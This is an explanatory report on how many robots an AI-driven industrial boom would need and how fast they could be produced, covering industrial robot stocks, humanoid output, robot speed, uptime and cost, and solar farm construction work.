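# How many robots an AI-driven industrial boom would need, and how fast they could be built

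## What counts as a robot, and how many there are now

In an AI-driven industrial boom, factories, power stations and machines would multiply much faster than in the past because artificial intelligence (AI) would plan, and eventually do, most of the work of building them. Software can spread across the world in hours, but machines that lift, weld and carry take time to build and require metal, motors and factory space. If AI could do the thinking, how many of these machines would the physical work require, and could they be built by 2030?

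The boom could begin with hardly any robots. AI systems might design a plant, order its parts and tell human workers through a phone or headset what to do next, so that people with little training could do skilled jobs. Production would then rise until workers ran short. Large numbers of robots would become necessary only at a later stage, when machines take over the manual work too. Denain and Rivière (2026) start from that later stage in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, and suppose that robots become able to do most manual tasks. Billions of people do physical work, so a robot that could replace one of them at a fraction of the cost would set off a demand shock, a sudden and almost unlimited rise in demand. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers stay in charge throughout, and they mostly set aside the possibility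 that robots build more robots, the feedback behind the idea of an industrial explosion.

How far the world is from that point depends on what counts as a robot. Factories had about five million industrial robots in service in 2025, most of them arms fixed in place. Manufacturers had made perhaps 40,000 humanoids by mid-2026, and few of those did paid work.

### Kinds of robot

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body that publishes a yearly count of robots, uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an industrial robot. IFR words it as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". *World Robotics 2025*, IFR's statistical yearbook, explains these terms (Müller, 2025). An axis is a direction in which the robot can turn or slide. "Automatically controlled" means that a program runs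 the arm, so an arm that a person steers with a joystick does not qualify. "Reprogrammable" means that a user can change the robot's motions without altering its mechanics. "Multipurpose" means that a user can adapt it to a different job, with physical alterations if necessary. The gripper or welding torch at the end of the arm does not count as part of the robot.

Most machines that meet this test are jointed arms or sliding gantries. IFR generally leaves out equipment that serves one special machine and is controlled by it, such as loaders for machine tools, devices that place components on circuit boards, and automated storage and retrieval systems. It includes the robots that move silicon wafers in chip plants because they have their own controllers. These exclusions matter for comparing IFR's totals with China's.

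The ISO defines a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for people or equipment. This broad class includes warehouse vehicles, floor cleaners and household vacuum cleaners, and most of these machines cannot pick anything up.

The robots that matter most for a boom are mobile manipulators, which fall between the two classes. A mobile manipulator is one or more arms on a base that moves on wheels, tracks or legs, and a humanoid is a mobile manipulator of roughly human shape and reach. Such a machine could move to a job, as a building site requires, while a fixed arm needs the job brought to it. Müller explains that when a robot arm is mounted on a self-driving platform, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. The same machine is therefore counted in both sets of statistics, and neither set shows how many such machines there are.

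### The installed base

Two quantities are easy to confuse. The operational stock is the number of robots in service at a given date, and annual output is the number made in a year. A simple relation connects them:

stock next year = stock this year + output − retirements

A country can therefore have a large stock of robots but a small output, as Japan does compared with China. Output of humanoids is rising fast, but their stock is still almost zero. Neither number measures how much work the robots do. A robot that runs three shifts a day and one that stands idle each add one to the stock.

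According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the world's operational stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 to 5 million, and factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, 11% more than the year before. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026), a Polish newspaper article on the same study, gives more precise figures of almost 5.1 million in service and 603,000 installed.

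IFR estimates the stock of about five million robots from yearly installations rather than by counting robots in factories. Outside Japan, where the national robot association reports its own figure, IFR assumes that every robot works for twelve years and then leaves service at once, so the stock is the sum of the last twelve years' installations. Müller's regional installation figures for 2014 to 2024, plus the 603,000 robots installed in 2025, add up to about 5.06 million, close to the stock IFR reports. The stock at the end of 2024 was 4,663,698, and adding the 2025 installations gives 5.27 million, roughly 200,000 more than the stock a year later. Those 200,000 robots, installed in 2013, must have dropped out of the count during 2025.

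The stock estimate depends heavily on the assumption that robots last twelve years. Müller mentions a pilot study from 2000 suggesting that the true average might be nearer fifteen years, which would add perhaps half a million robots to the stock. But Müller expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five years. If every robot lasted only five years, the same installations would give a stock of about 2.7 million. That is an extreme case, since most robots are not low-cost, but the low-cost share is growing and the twelve-year rule does not account for this. IFR keeps the rule because it sees no feasible way to observe the real stock.

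At 9% growth a year, the stock doubles in about eight years (ln 2 / ln 1.09 ≈ 8.0). It used to grow faster. Müller gives an average of 11% a year from 2019 to 2024, a rate that would double the stock in under seven years.

Retirements will also slow the stock's growth more from now on. Under the twelve-year rule, roughly 390,000 robots from 2017 will leave the count in 2029, about twice as many as left it in 2025. If output stayed at 603,000 a year, the stock would grow by about 400,000 robots in 2025 but only a little over 200,000 in 2029. It would eventually level off at twelve times annual output, or 7.2 million. For the stock to keep doubling, output must keep growing, especially for robots that wear out sooner than industrial arms.

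### Where the robots are

China dominates both quantities, and output more than stock. The table gives IFR's installations for 2025; the shares are of the 603,000 total.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |
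| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 4% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% | 2% |

Annual robot installations rose by about 61,000 worldwide between 2024 and 2025, or 11%, and China accounted for about 59,000 of that increase. Installations in the rest of the world stayed close to 250,000. Japan installed about 8,000 fewer robots than in 2024 and Europe about 12,000 fewer, a drop of 14%, to 73,000, according to Rzeczpospolita. The United States installed about 4,000 more and India a little over 1,000 more, so most of the growth that offset these declines came from other markets or from robots that IFR does not assign to a country.

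China's share of the stock is smaller, because the stock includes robots installed in earlier years. At the end of 2024, by Müller's figures, China had 2,027,190 industrial robots, 43% of the world's total, compared with 450,530 in Japan, 821,384 in Europe and 542,464 in the Americas. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) adds that the Chinese stock had doubled within three years. That is the fastest growth in this report for a large stock of working robots, and it happened without any major advance in what robots could do.

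The breakdown by industry shows that little of this equipment does work close to what a boom would need first. Of the 542,076 robots installed worldwide in 2024, electrical and electronics makers took 128,899, the car industry 126,088, and makers of metal goods and machinery 88,777. Plastics and chemicals took 26,491 and food 20,792. IFR classifies construction separately, but the summary figures combine it with all the remaining industries, which together took 77,752. The customer's industry is unknown for another 73,277 robots. China's pattern in 2025 was similar. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists 96,400 robots for electronics, 78,900 for cars and 78,700 for metal and machinery, the last up 44% in a year.

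Even in manufacturing, people far outnumber robots. The world average in 2024 was 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 56 people. Some of those robots do the work of several welders, so a robot can't simply be counted as one worker, but the ratio gives an idea of how far today's stock is from an economy in which machines do most of the manual work.

### Output of other kinds of robot

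Denain and Rivière estimate production for five kinds of machine, including the ones that IFR's industrial count omits. The doubling times in their table are for annual output, not stock, and are based on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
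| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

The column adds up to nearly 50 million robots a year, but that total has almost no bearing on industrial work. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which have no arms, so better AI would not let them handle objects. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports a similar figure for consumer robots, almost 34.2 million sold in 2025. Drones can survey a site and carry small loads, but ordinary drones cannot assemble anything. Arms and humanoids, the two rows whose machines routinely handle objects, make up little more than 1% of the total.

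Quadrupeds mostly do inspection, security and surveillance work. Denain and Rivière consider their growth the more reliable of the two fast trends, because real uses and steep price cuts have driven output from a few thousand to 81,000. Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

The six-month doubling time for humanoids deserves less trust. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million, because a small maker can do it with hand assembly and its suppliers' spare capacity. Most buyers so far have also wanted humanoids for research or publicity rather than useful work, so the trend reflects demand that will not last in its present form. Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at the same early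 stage, even before anyone has invested heavily in automated production lines for them.

The figure for arms looks solid, but the eight-year doubling time is questionable. Denain and Rivière published their figure of 570,000 in April 2026, before IFR's final count of 603,000, and the two agree within 6%. But IFR had already counted 552,946 installations in 2022. Growth to 603,000 three years later works out to about 3% a year, and at that rate output would take about 24 years to double. The choice of years explains part of the difference, since 2022 was a record, the next two years were flat, and 2025 alone brought growth of 11%. A doubling time of eight years fairly describes a longer period in this industry but overstates growth from 2022 to 2025.

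A sample of 238 suppliers surveyed by IFR sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, mainly vehicles that carry goods around warehouses and factories. Robots that guide visitors or provide a remote presence came next, then floor cleaners. IFR does not publish how many professional service robots are in use. Its sales figures are also incomplete, because the sample changes from year to year and IFR does not scale it up to the whole industry. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) mentions 944 known producers of service robots, though many of them do not yet have a product to sell.

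IFR does not count mobile manipulators separately, but its transport and logistics class gives a rough upper bound. If a wheeled base with an arm is sold to a factory or warehouse, its base would most naturally be counted in that class, so the sampled suppliers almost certainly sold no more than 117,500 of these machines in 2025. The real number is probably a small fraction of that, because most self-driving vehicles in the class cannot handle objects. The bound leaves out sales by suppliers outside the sample and mobile manipulators for laboratories or farms, which would be in other classes. Even so, the estimate would have to be very wrong for annual sales of wheeled mobile manipulators to come near those of fixed arms.

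### Why Chinese output exceeds the world total

China made 635,056 industrial robots from January to July 2026, up 28.5% on the same months of 2025, according to National Bureau of Statistics figures reported by NDTV (2026). That seven-month total is higher than IFR's count for the whole world in a full year. China made 98,677 in July alone, and at that pace it would make nearly 1.2 million a year.

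Rapid growth cannot explain the gap, because the gap already existed in 2025. The reported growth rate implies that China made about 494,000 robots in the first seven months of that year. IFR counts 354,000 industrial robots installed in China in all of 2025, from Chinese and foreign suppliers together. The remaining 140,000 would have had to go abroad, where customers installed about 250,000 robots that year from all makers, including the large Japanese and European ones. If the first seven months were typical, Chinese output for 2025 was about 850,000, which is roughly a quarter of a million, or 40%, more than IFR's figure for installations worldwide.

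Some of the difference may come from timing. IFR tries to count robots when users install them, though it accepts data on shipments, and a robot can spend months in transit, in a warehouse or with the firm that builds it into a production line. But it is hard to believe that unsold stocks could be as large as the gap year after year. Incomplete coverage is a more likely explanation. The Chinese industry association that supplies IFR with data can by law report only on its members. IFR also collects figures directly from suppliers, and Müller maintains that the result covers almost the whole industry, but China has many small makers and some may be missing from both sources.

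The difference in definitions is probably the main reason for the gap. NDTV's report gives the bureau's total but doesn't describe the machines it includes. If the bureau counts simple handling devices and machine-tool loaders that IFR leaves out as dedicated equipment, its total could be hundreds of thousands higher without including any more car-welding arms. This is an inference from the size of the gap, and the bureau's own definition would settle it.

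IFR's series is safer for calculating stock and output, because its definition is public and IFR calculates stock from installations by a known rule. Adding Chinese production to IFR's stock would mix two different sets of machines. The Chinese series is still good evidence of the trend, because it is monthly and extends a year beyond IFR's. Its 28.5% growth in 2026 suggests that the 2025 surge in Chinese installations has not faded.

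### Humanoids shipped so far

Counts of humanoids also differ because only some include small machines for hobbyists and laboratories. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025. The IFR reports about 7,000 sold, but it counts only models taller than 140 centimetres that their makers intend for commercial and professional use beyond research and entertainment. If both figures are right, more than half of 2025's humanoids were small models or machines for research or entertainment.

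The best count for 2026 comes from the market research firm Smart Analytics Global. *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports the firm's estimates for the first half of the year. AgiBot, a Chinese company, shipped about 8,400 humanoids, 44% of the world market, which implies a total of about 19,000. Its rival Unitree shipped about 5,900. Chinese firms accounted for more than 97% of shipments, so companies from all other countries, including the US, shipped fewer than 600 in total.

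Those 19,000 fit the fast trend fairly well. If output doubles every six months, 16,000 in 2025 becomes 64,000 in 2026, with about 21,000 of them in the first half. The market therefore kept up its anomalous pace, or nearly did, for six months after the period Denain and Rivière used to estimate it. Chinese officials expect the country to make more than 100,000 in 2026, which would require output in the second half to be at least four times that of the first.

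Cheap consumer models could bring the total closer to that figure without adding much industrial capacity. PrimeBOT, another Chinese firm, announced its 10,000th "personal robot" on 8 November 2026, two weeks after its 5,000th. Its models start at 19,999 yuan, about $3,000, and the company began delivering them only in October. That pace equals 130,000 robots a year, eight times the world's humanoid output in 2025, but the figure is based on two weeks of a product launch and on the company's own statement. Zhang says the robots will probably be used in homes, shops and schools. A production count that includes them gives each one the same weight as a full-size model for factory work.

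Smart Analytics Global's estimates, as Zhang reports them, do not list industrial humanoids separately. If full-size professional models kept the share implied by the 2025 figures (7,000 of 16,000), they would make up about 8,000 of the 19,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. That share may well have risen or fallen since, so 8,000 is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

Even fewer humanoids are in productive use. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (May 2026) described their abilities in real production as limited to demonstrators and pilot projects. IFR reported in September that most applications were still specialised and often needed a person to operate the robot remotely. Under the ISO's wording, a remotely operated manipulator is a robotic device, not a robot. IFR represents the makers of conventional industrial robots, so it may be inclined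 to understate what humanoids can do, but Denain and Rivière, who have no such interest, also judge that most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work.

The closest thing to an industrial humanoid workforce is in the factories that make humanoids. The Chinese company UBTECH opened one in Liuzhou in September 2026, with a capacity of 10,000 robots a year, mainly its Walker S and Cruzr series. At the company's advertised pace of one robot every ten minutes, the factory would make that many in about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year. NDTV reports that humanoids there load, stack and carry materials. Collaborative robots at rotating tables help with assembly, and driverless vehicles handle transport across the factory.

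## How much human work one robot can do, and at what cost

One robot added to the stock may do the work of four people or of a small part of one person. Turning a count of robots into an amount of work takes three more numbers: the hours a year for which the owner schedules each robot, its speed compared with a person's, and its uptime, the share of scheduled hours in which it is working, not charging, waiting or under repair. The relation is:

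robots needed = human hours of work per year ÷ (scheduled hours per robot × speed relative to a human × uptime)

### From human hours to robots

A workforce of 1,000 people who each work 2,000 hours a year supplies 2 million hours of labor. About 228 robots could do the same work if they matched human speed and ran all 8,760 hours of the year (2,000,000 ÷ 8,760). At half human speed and 70% uptime, each robot does 8,760 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 3,066 human hours of work a year, so the same job takes about 650 robots. The worker-equivalent, the number of robots that does one full-time worker's job, is 0.23 in the first case and 0.65 in the second.

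| Schedule | Speed relative to a human | Uptime | Human hours of work per robot per year | Robots to replace 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8,760 hours | 100% | 100% | 8,760 | 228 |
| All 8,760 hours | 50% | 70% | 3,066 | 652 |
| All 8,760 hours | 25% | 70% | 1,533 | 1,305 |
| 10 hours a day (3,650) | 50% | 70% | 1,278 | 1,566 |
| One shift (2,000 hours) | 50% | 70% | 700 | 2,857 |

Because the three factors multiply, halving any of them doubles the number of robots needed. The factor that varies most therefore matters most, and at present that is speed. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a task-by-task review for Epoch AI, judge that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Their point that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day holds only near the fast end of that range. Twenty hours a day is 7,300 hours a year, enough to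 match a full-time worker if the robot is no more than about 3.7 times slower. If it is ten times slower, replacing one worker takes almost three robots, before any allowance for downtime. Once robots get close to human speed, the schedule matters most, since a robot that runs around the clock all year works 4.4 times as many hours as one on a single shift.

The formula also assumes that work can wait until a robot is free, but much work can't. Suppose a parcel depot receives half of its daily parcels during four hours of the evening and must sort them immediately. It needs three times as many robots as the daily average implies, and most of them stand idle for the other twenty hours. Single shifts also increase the number needed, because if a factory closes at night when its human staff and suppliers do, its robots stop too. Robots could work outdoors at night under floodlights, but noise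 limits, deliveries and human co-workers might still restrict them to daytime. In the table, going from round-the-clock work to ten hours a day raises the fleet from 652 robots to 1,566.

### Measured speed

Most of the available measurements come from robot makers, who choose the task. The closest result to human speed comes from a ten-hour parcel-sorting contest between an intern and a Figure 03 humanoid, which the American company Figure AI staged and livestreamed in May 2026. *Silicon Valley test pits human against robot* (Choi, 2026) reports that the intern sorted 12,924 parcels and the robot 12,734, or about 2.8 seconds per parcel for each. The ten hours included the intern's meals and breaks, so this is a fair comparison of output over a long shift, and the robot sorted 98.5% as many parcels as the intern. Rivière and Denain estimate that in an earlier one-hour demonstration of similar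 work, a Figure robot was about four times slower than an average worker.

The contest conditions were still very different from those in a working depot. The human contestant was an intern, not an experienced sorter, and Figure ran the test on its own premises. techAU's *Figure's fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* reports that the conveyor looped the same parcels back to the robot, and that the robot occasionally misjudged its grip or dropped a bag.

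Humanoids are slower in factories. At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, Kuavo humanoids from the company Leju load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they take 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker, so they run at roughly 40% of human speed. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTECH estimates its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker and aims to reach 80% by 2027. UBTECH's estimate of current productivity is one of the more believable numbers because a manufacturer has little reason to understate its product's performance.

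BMW, a Figure customer, uses one of the company's robots at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, to move components from containers into trolleys and then pull the trolleys away. BMW's head of logistics there said such robots are "still slower than humans" but improving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). BMW doesn't say by how much they are slower. Vanguardia's *Robots humanoides*, which covers a press visit to the plant in June 2026, describes the robot's movements as slow and stiff.

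An earlier trial at the same plant has better numbers, though they come from the developer. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment in which Figure 02 robots placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture, three per cycle, to within 5 millimetres. The job required an 84-second cycle, but Figure did not publish the cycle time its robots achieved. Its totals of over 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours work out to an average of about 150 seconds per cycle. The robots may have missed the required pace, or may have spent much of the time waiting for the line.

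In a few trials, robots have worked faster than people. A G2 robot from the Chinese company PIABOT Robotics tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, where a worker had taken about 18, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). At that speed the robot would produce 40% more per hour, but this compares its best time with the worker's usual one, and the results from the company's other trials were supplied by the company. Half of human speed is a reasonable central assumption in 2026 for a general-purpose robot at a station engineers have prepared for it, but too high for a robot sent to an unfamiliar job.

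### Failures and human help

How often a robot fails depends on its pace as well as its success rate. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time and makes one attempt a minute fails, on average, every hour and forty minutes. *Habilis-β* (2026), a technical paper on a robot control model, proposes a better test, in which the robot repeats a task without a break, typically for an hour, and is scored on both the work done and the number of times a person has to step in. An intervention is counted whenever the robot exceeds a time limit for the task or an operator stops it. Companies seldom publish intervention counts for factory trials, but their success rates and cycle times give the average time between failed attempts.

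At Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90%, according to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*. Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars* reports that two humanoids at Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing fitted wheel nuts at the line's pace of one car every 76 seconds and completed 90.2% of the work over three hours. AgiBot's G2 robots inspected tablets on a live production line and sorted out the faulty ones, with a success rate of over 99.9% at up to 310 units an hour, according to Infobae's *Robots humanoides ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas en fábricas* (2026). DYNA Robotics' DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, according to Rivière and Denain.

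| Trial | Success rate | Pace | Average time between failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid at Siemens | above 90% | 60 an hour | 10 minutes or more |
| Xiaomi car plant | 90.2% | one every 76 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Leju at ZhaoFeng | above 98% | one every 35–40 seconds | about 30 minutes or more |
| AgiBot tablet line | above 99.9% | up to 310 an hour | about 3 hours or more |
| DYNA-1 napkins | 99.4% | about 35 an hour | nearly 5 hours |

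A failed attempt does not always require a person to step in. DYNA-1 spoiled an estimated five napkins but ran the whole day without an intervention, because a badly folded napkin does not stop the next one from being folded. (DYNA's claim of 60% of human speed looks generous, since it implies that a person takes a minute to fold a napkin.) Short trials can't establish high reliability. PIABOT's robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 760.

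The cost of a failure depends on where it happens. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* estimates that a factory with 99% reliability has about five hours of downtime a month, and that a stopped production line costs tens of thousands of dollars a minute. At $10,000 a minute, three minutes of downtime would cost as much as a $30,000 robot. This may be why so many trials involve sorting, or loading from a container, where a person can fix a mistake before it delays the line.

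Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, can hide the robot's failures. Focus.ua's *Человекоподобные роботы с ИИ сортируют посылки без помощи людей* reports that some viewers of Figure's livestream suspected from the robots' gestures that a person in a virtual-reality headset was controlling them. Figure maintains that the system was fully autonomous, but the main evidence for this is the company's own word. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, reported many unusual cases that needed teleoperation, according to Rivière and Denain. Neither company gives the share of robot hours that were teleoperated. Even a small share matters for a slow robot. A robot working at half human speed saves 30 minutes of human work per hour. If a person has to control it for 12 minutes of that hour, the net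 saving falls to 18 minutes.

All these factory results come from tasks the robots had practised. Leju's humanoids needed about 15,000 training grasps before they could hold ZhaoFeng's bearing parts steadily, and engineers had to keep updating the data because of oil on the floor, changing light and people passing. Success rates drop sharply away from a prepared station. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure tested its robots on household jobs in 30 homes they had never been in, and they finished 56% of the trials. A version without Figure's dataset of human behaviour managed 9%, so progress has been fast, but a building site would be more like those homes than like a bearing factory.

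### Batteries, spare robots and real uptime

Long demonstrations usually measure how long a workstation stays busy, which can be much longer than any one robot works. In Figure's parcel test, another robot stepped in whenever one left to recharge, and techAU counted four robots taking turns at a single station. Running all year at nearly human speed, that station would do the work of more than four full-time people. This works out to 0.23 robots per worker if only the robot at the station is counted, but nearly 1 if all four are. Figure may have rotated more robots than it needed, since two would be enough if charging took no longer than working.

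Uptime per robot was also moderate at BMW. Figure's robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, which comes to about 1,300 hours over six months. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the trial used two robots. If the 1,250 hours are their combined total over those six months, each robot ran for about half of its shift hours.

ZhaoFeng's robots ran far less. After a year, its 15 humanoids had run for about 1,000 hours and finished 60,000 parts, or one part a minute. That pace is plausible for one robot but much too slow for fifteen, so the 1,000 hours are most likely the total for the fleet. Each robot would then have worked about 70 hours, or 3% of a normal single-shift year. A production count would include all 15 as industrial humanoids in service, but together they ran for only half the hours one person works in a year, and did less than half that person's work because they are slower.

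Better batteries should raise uptime. UBTECH says its Walker S3, unveiled in November 2026, can work for up to eight hours on a charge and have its batteries changed one at a time without shutting down (TechNode, *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life*, 2026). A robot that can swap batteries in minutes loses almost no time to charging. But some of the advertised battery life may be unusable. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, keeps 60 minutes in reserve so that a pause in its workspace does not leave it stranded with an empty battery, according to IEEE Spectrum. Breakdowns also reduce uptime. The forearm was the hardware that failed most often on Figure's robots at BMW, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

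### Machines built for one job

Much industrial work does not need humanoid robots. For the loading job at ZhaoFeng, City News Service reports a cycle of about 10 seconds for a fixed robotic arm, 15 for a person, and 35 to 40 for the humanoid. One arm therefore does the work of nearly four humanoids, as long as the part and the machine stay the same. Humanoids make sense where the part or machine changes, for example in smaller firms that often change their production lines and would have to adapt a fixed arm each time.

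The ratio of one robot per worker fits vehicles even less well. Rivière and Denain report that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving haul trucks in mines. Each truck replaces its drivers on every shift and needs no robot in the cab. An autonomous excavator replaces its operator in the same way. The formula should count the operator's hours, not the far larger number of hours that people with shovels would have needed. Automating an excavator that a site already has requires control equipment but no new machine.

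Stretch, a box-unloading robot from Boston Dynamics, shows how well a narrow design can do. It appears to unload boxes faster than people, and roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put reliability in this kind of warehouse work above 99%. Stretch robots had unloaded 50 million boxes by December 2026 (Henry-Fellows, 2026, *US autonomous robot passes 50 million boxes unloaded*), compared with the 130,000 parcels in Figure's livestream. However, an employee still has to take the robot to each container.

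Redesigning tasks also changes how many robots are needed. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that production needs dexterity today because engineers designed it around people with hands. He notes that a robot's tool needs no handle or trigger and can sit directly on the arm. He expects an automated economy to rely on factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases of many sizes. Some carmakers are already sceptical of the human shape. Carscoops quotes General Motors' product chief as saying that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are". Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calls humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

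If robot arms and driverless vehicles took over half of the 1,000 workers' hours in the earlier example, the number of general-purpose robots needed would fall from about 650 to about 325. The arms and vehicles would add to the total number of machines, by an amount that depends on the task. An estimate that replaces every worker with humanoids therefore probably overstates how many general-purpose robots a boom needs, if there is time to redesign the work. If there isn't, robots that fit the existing workplace have the advantage.

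### Prices now and at scale

Prices for robots with arms vary widely. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500. The American company 1X charges $20,000 for its home humanoid, Neo, or $500 a month. Rivière and Denain put Figure's full-size humanoid at $130,000 and Stretch at an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. The G1 is the cheapest of these but is not a substitute for an industrial worker, so a low price for "a humanoid" can mislead.

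Estimates of future robot prices depend mainly on how fast costs fall as output grows. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts from $100,000 per robot and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar energy. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to roughly $10,000. Todd says the fall in other industries ranges from 5% to 40% per doubling. At 5%, the same growth would bring the price to about $60,000, and at 40% to about $600. Nobody has yet observed the rate for humanoids at large volumes.

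Binder reaches a similar price by comparing materials. A humanoid uses metal, motors, batteries and electronics much as a car does, so at car-industry volumes it should cost tens of thousands of dollars. Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. The bank Morgan Stanley is much more cautious, expecting the price to fall from about $200,000 today to $50,000 by 2050, with a billion humanoids in service by then (cited in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check*, 2026). Roughly 40,000 humanoids had been made by mid-2026, and reaching a billion would take between 14 and 15 doublings, so Morgan Stanley's forecast amounts to a price drop of only about 9% per doubling.

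### How soon a robot pays for itself

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or 42 days of round-the-clock work. Over the full 8,760 hours of a year, it would do work worth about $263,000. The $30,000 price is within the range of current targets, but the calculation optimistically assumes that the robot does an hour of human work in every hour of the year, which amounts to replacing more than four full-time workers.

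At half speed and half uptime, the robot does a quarter of that work, worth $7.50 per scheduled hour. It then pays for itself in 4,000 scheduled hours, which takes about five and a half months around the clock or two years on a single shift of 2,000 hours a year.

Running costs lengthen this further. Todd assumes that annual maintenance costs 33% of the purchase price, or $9,900 here. Electricity adds less than $300 a year even if the robot runs constantly, assuming it draws 0.3 kilowatts at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Supervision costs much more, but no public data establish how much of it a fleet needs. The table assumes one person at $30 an hour for every ten robots, which adds $3 per robot for each scheduled hour. It leaves out installation, which can be a large cost.

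| Case (all 8,760 hours scheduled) | Work done per year | Running costs per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 robot, full speed and uptime | $262,800 | none | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 robot, half speed and half uptime | $65,700 | none | 5½ months |
| The same with maintenance and electricity | $65,700 | about $10,200 | 6½ months |
| The same with one supervisor per ten robots | $65,700 | about $36,400 | 12 months |
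| The same with a $100,000 robot | $65,700 | about $59,500 | 16 years |

A $100,000 robot would wear out before it paid for itself on these terms, because Todd expects a robot to last about three years of continuous work. A $30,000 robot would pay for itself, but only if each supervisor could look after at least about five robots. With fewer, running costs would cancel out the savings. How many robots one person can supervise depends on how reliable they are. If a robot fails every ten minutes, which is consistent with the success rate at Siemens, and each failure takes a person two minutes to fix, one person can look after five robots at most. If it fails every three hours, the same person could look after about 90. Todd also allows for computing costs of up to $10 an hour at first, two-thirds of what a half-speed robot earns while it works, but expects them to fall quickly.

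Payback also depends on wages. If the worker costs $6 an hour instead of $30, the simple payback at half speed and half uptime grows from five and a half months to 27 months, though supervisors would be cheaper too. Most industry estimates lie between these extremes. The bank Citigroup, also cited by Interesting Engineering, puts industrial payback at as little as 36 weeks. Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots handle cloth in garment factories, estimates about 18 months at current efficiency for a robot that separates pieces of one type of fabric with 97% success. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that its robots still can't run a whole production flow without people.

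## Robots for building solar farms

A large solar farm suits machines better than most construction sites because crews repeat a few simple tasks hundreds of thousands of times on open ground. Robots already drive piles and place panels on commercial projects. About 15 panel-placing machines could place all the panels needed to build one gigawatt (GW) of solar farms a year. But by a rough estimate, driving piles and placing panels make up only about an eighth of the labour on site. If humanoids had to do everything else, building each gigawatt a year would take hundreds of them working around the clock, or thousands working a single shift.

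### The order of work and the labour it takes

First, surveyors set the position of each row and bulldozers level the ground. Crews then drive steel piles into the soil, mount racking on them and attach the panels. On many large farms the racking is a tracker, a row of steel tubes that turns the panels to follow the sun. Electricians join the panels into strings to reach the right voltage and run cables through trenches to equipment that converts the current for the grid. Finally, they connect the farm to the grid and test it. The developer Arevon (2026) estimates that construction takes 12 to 18 months.

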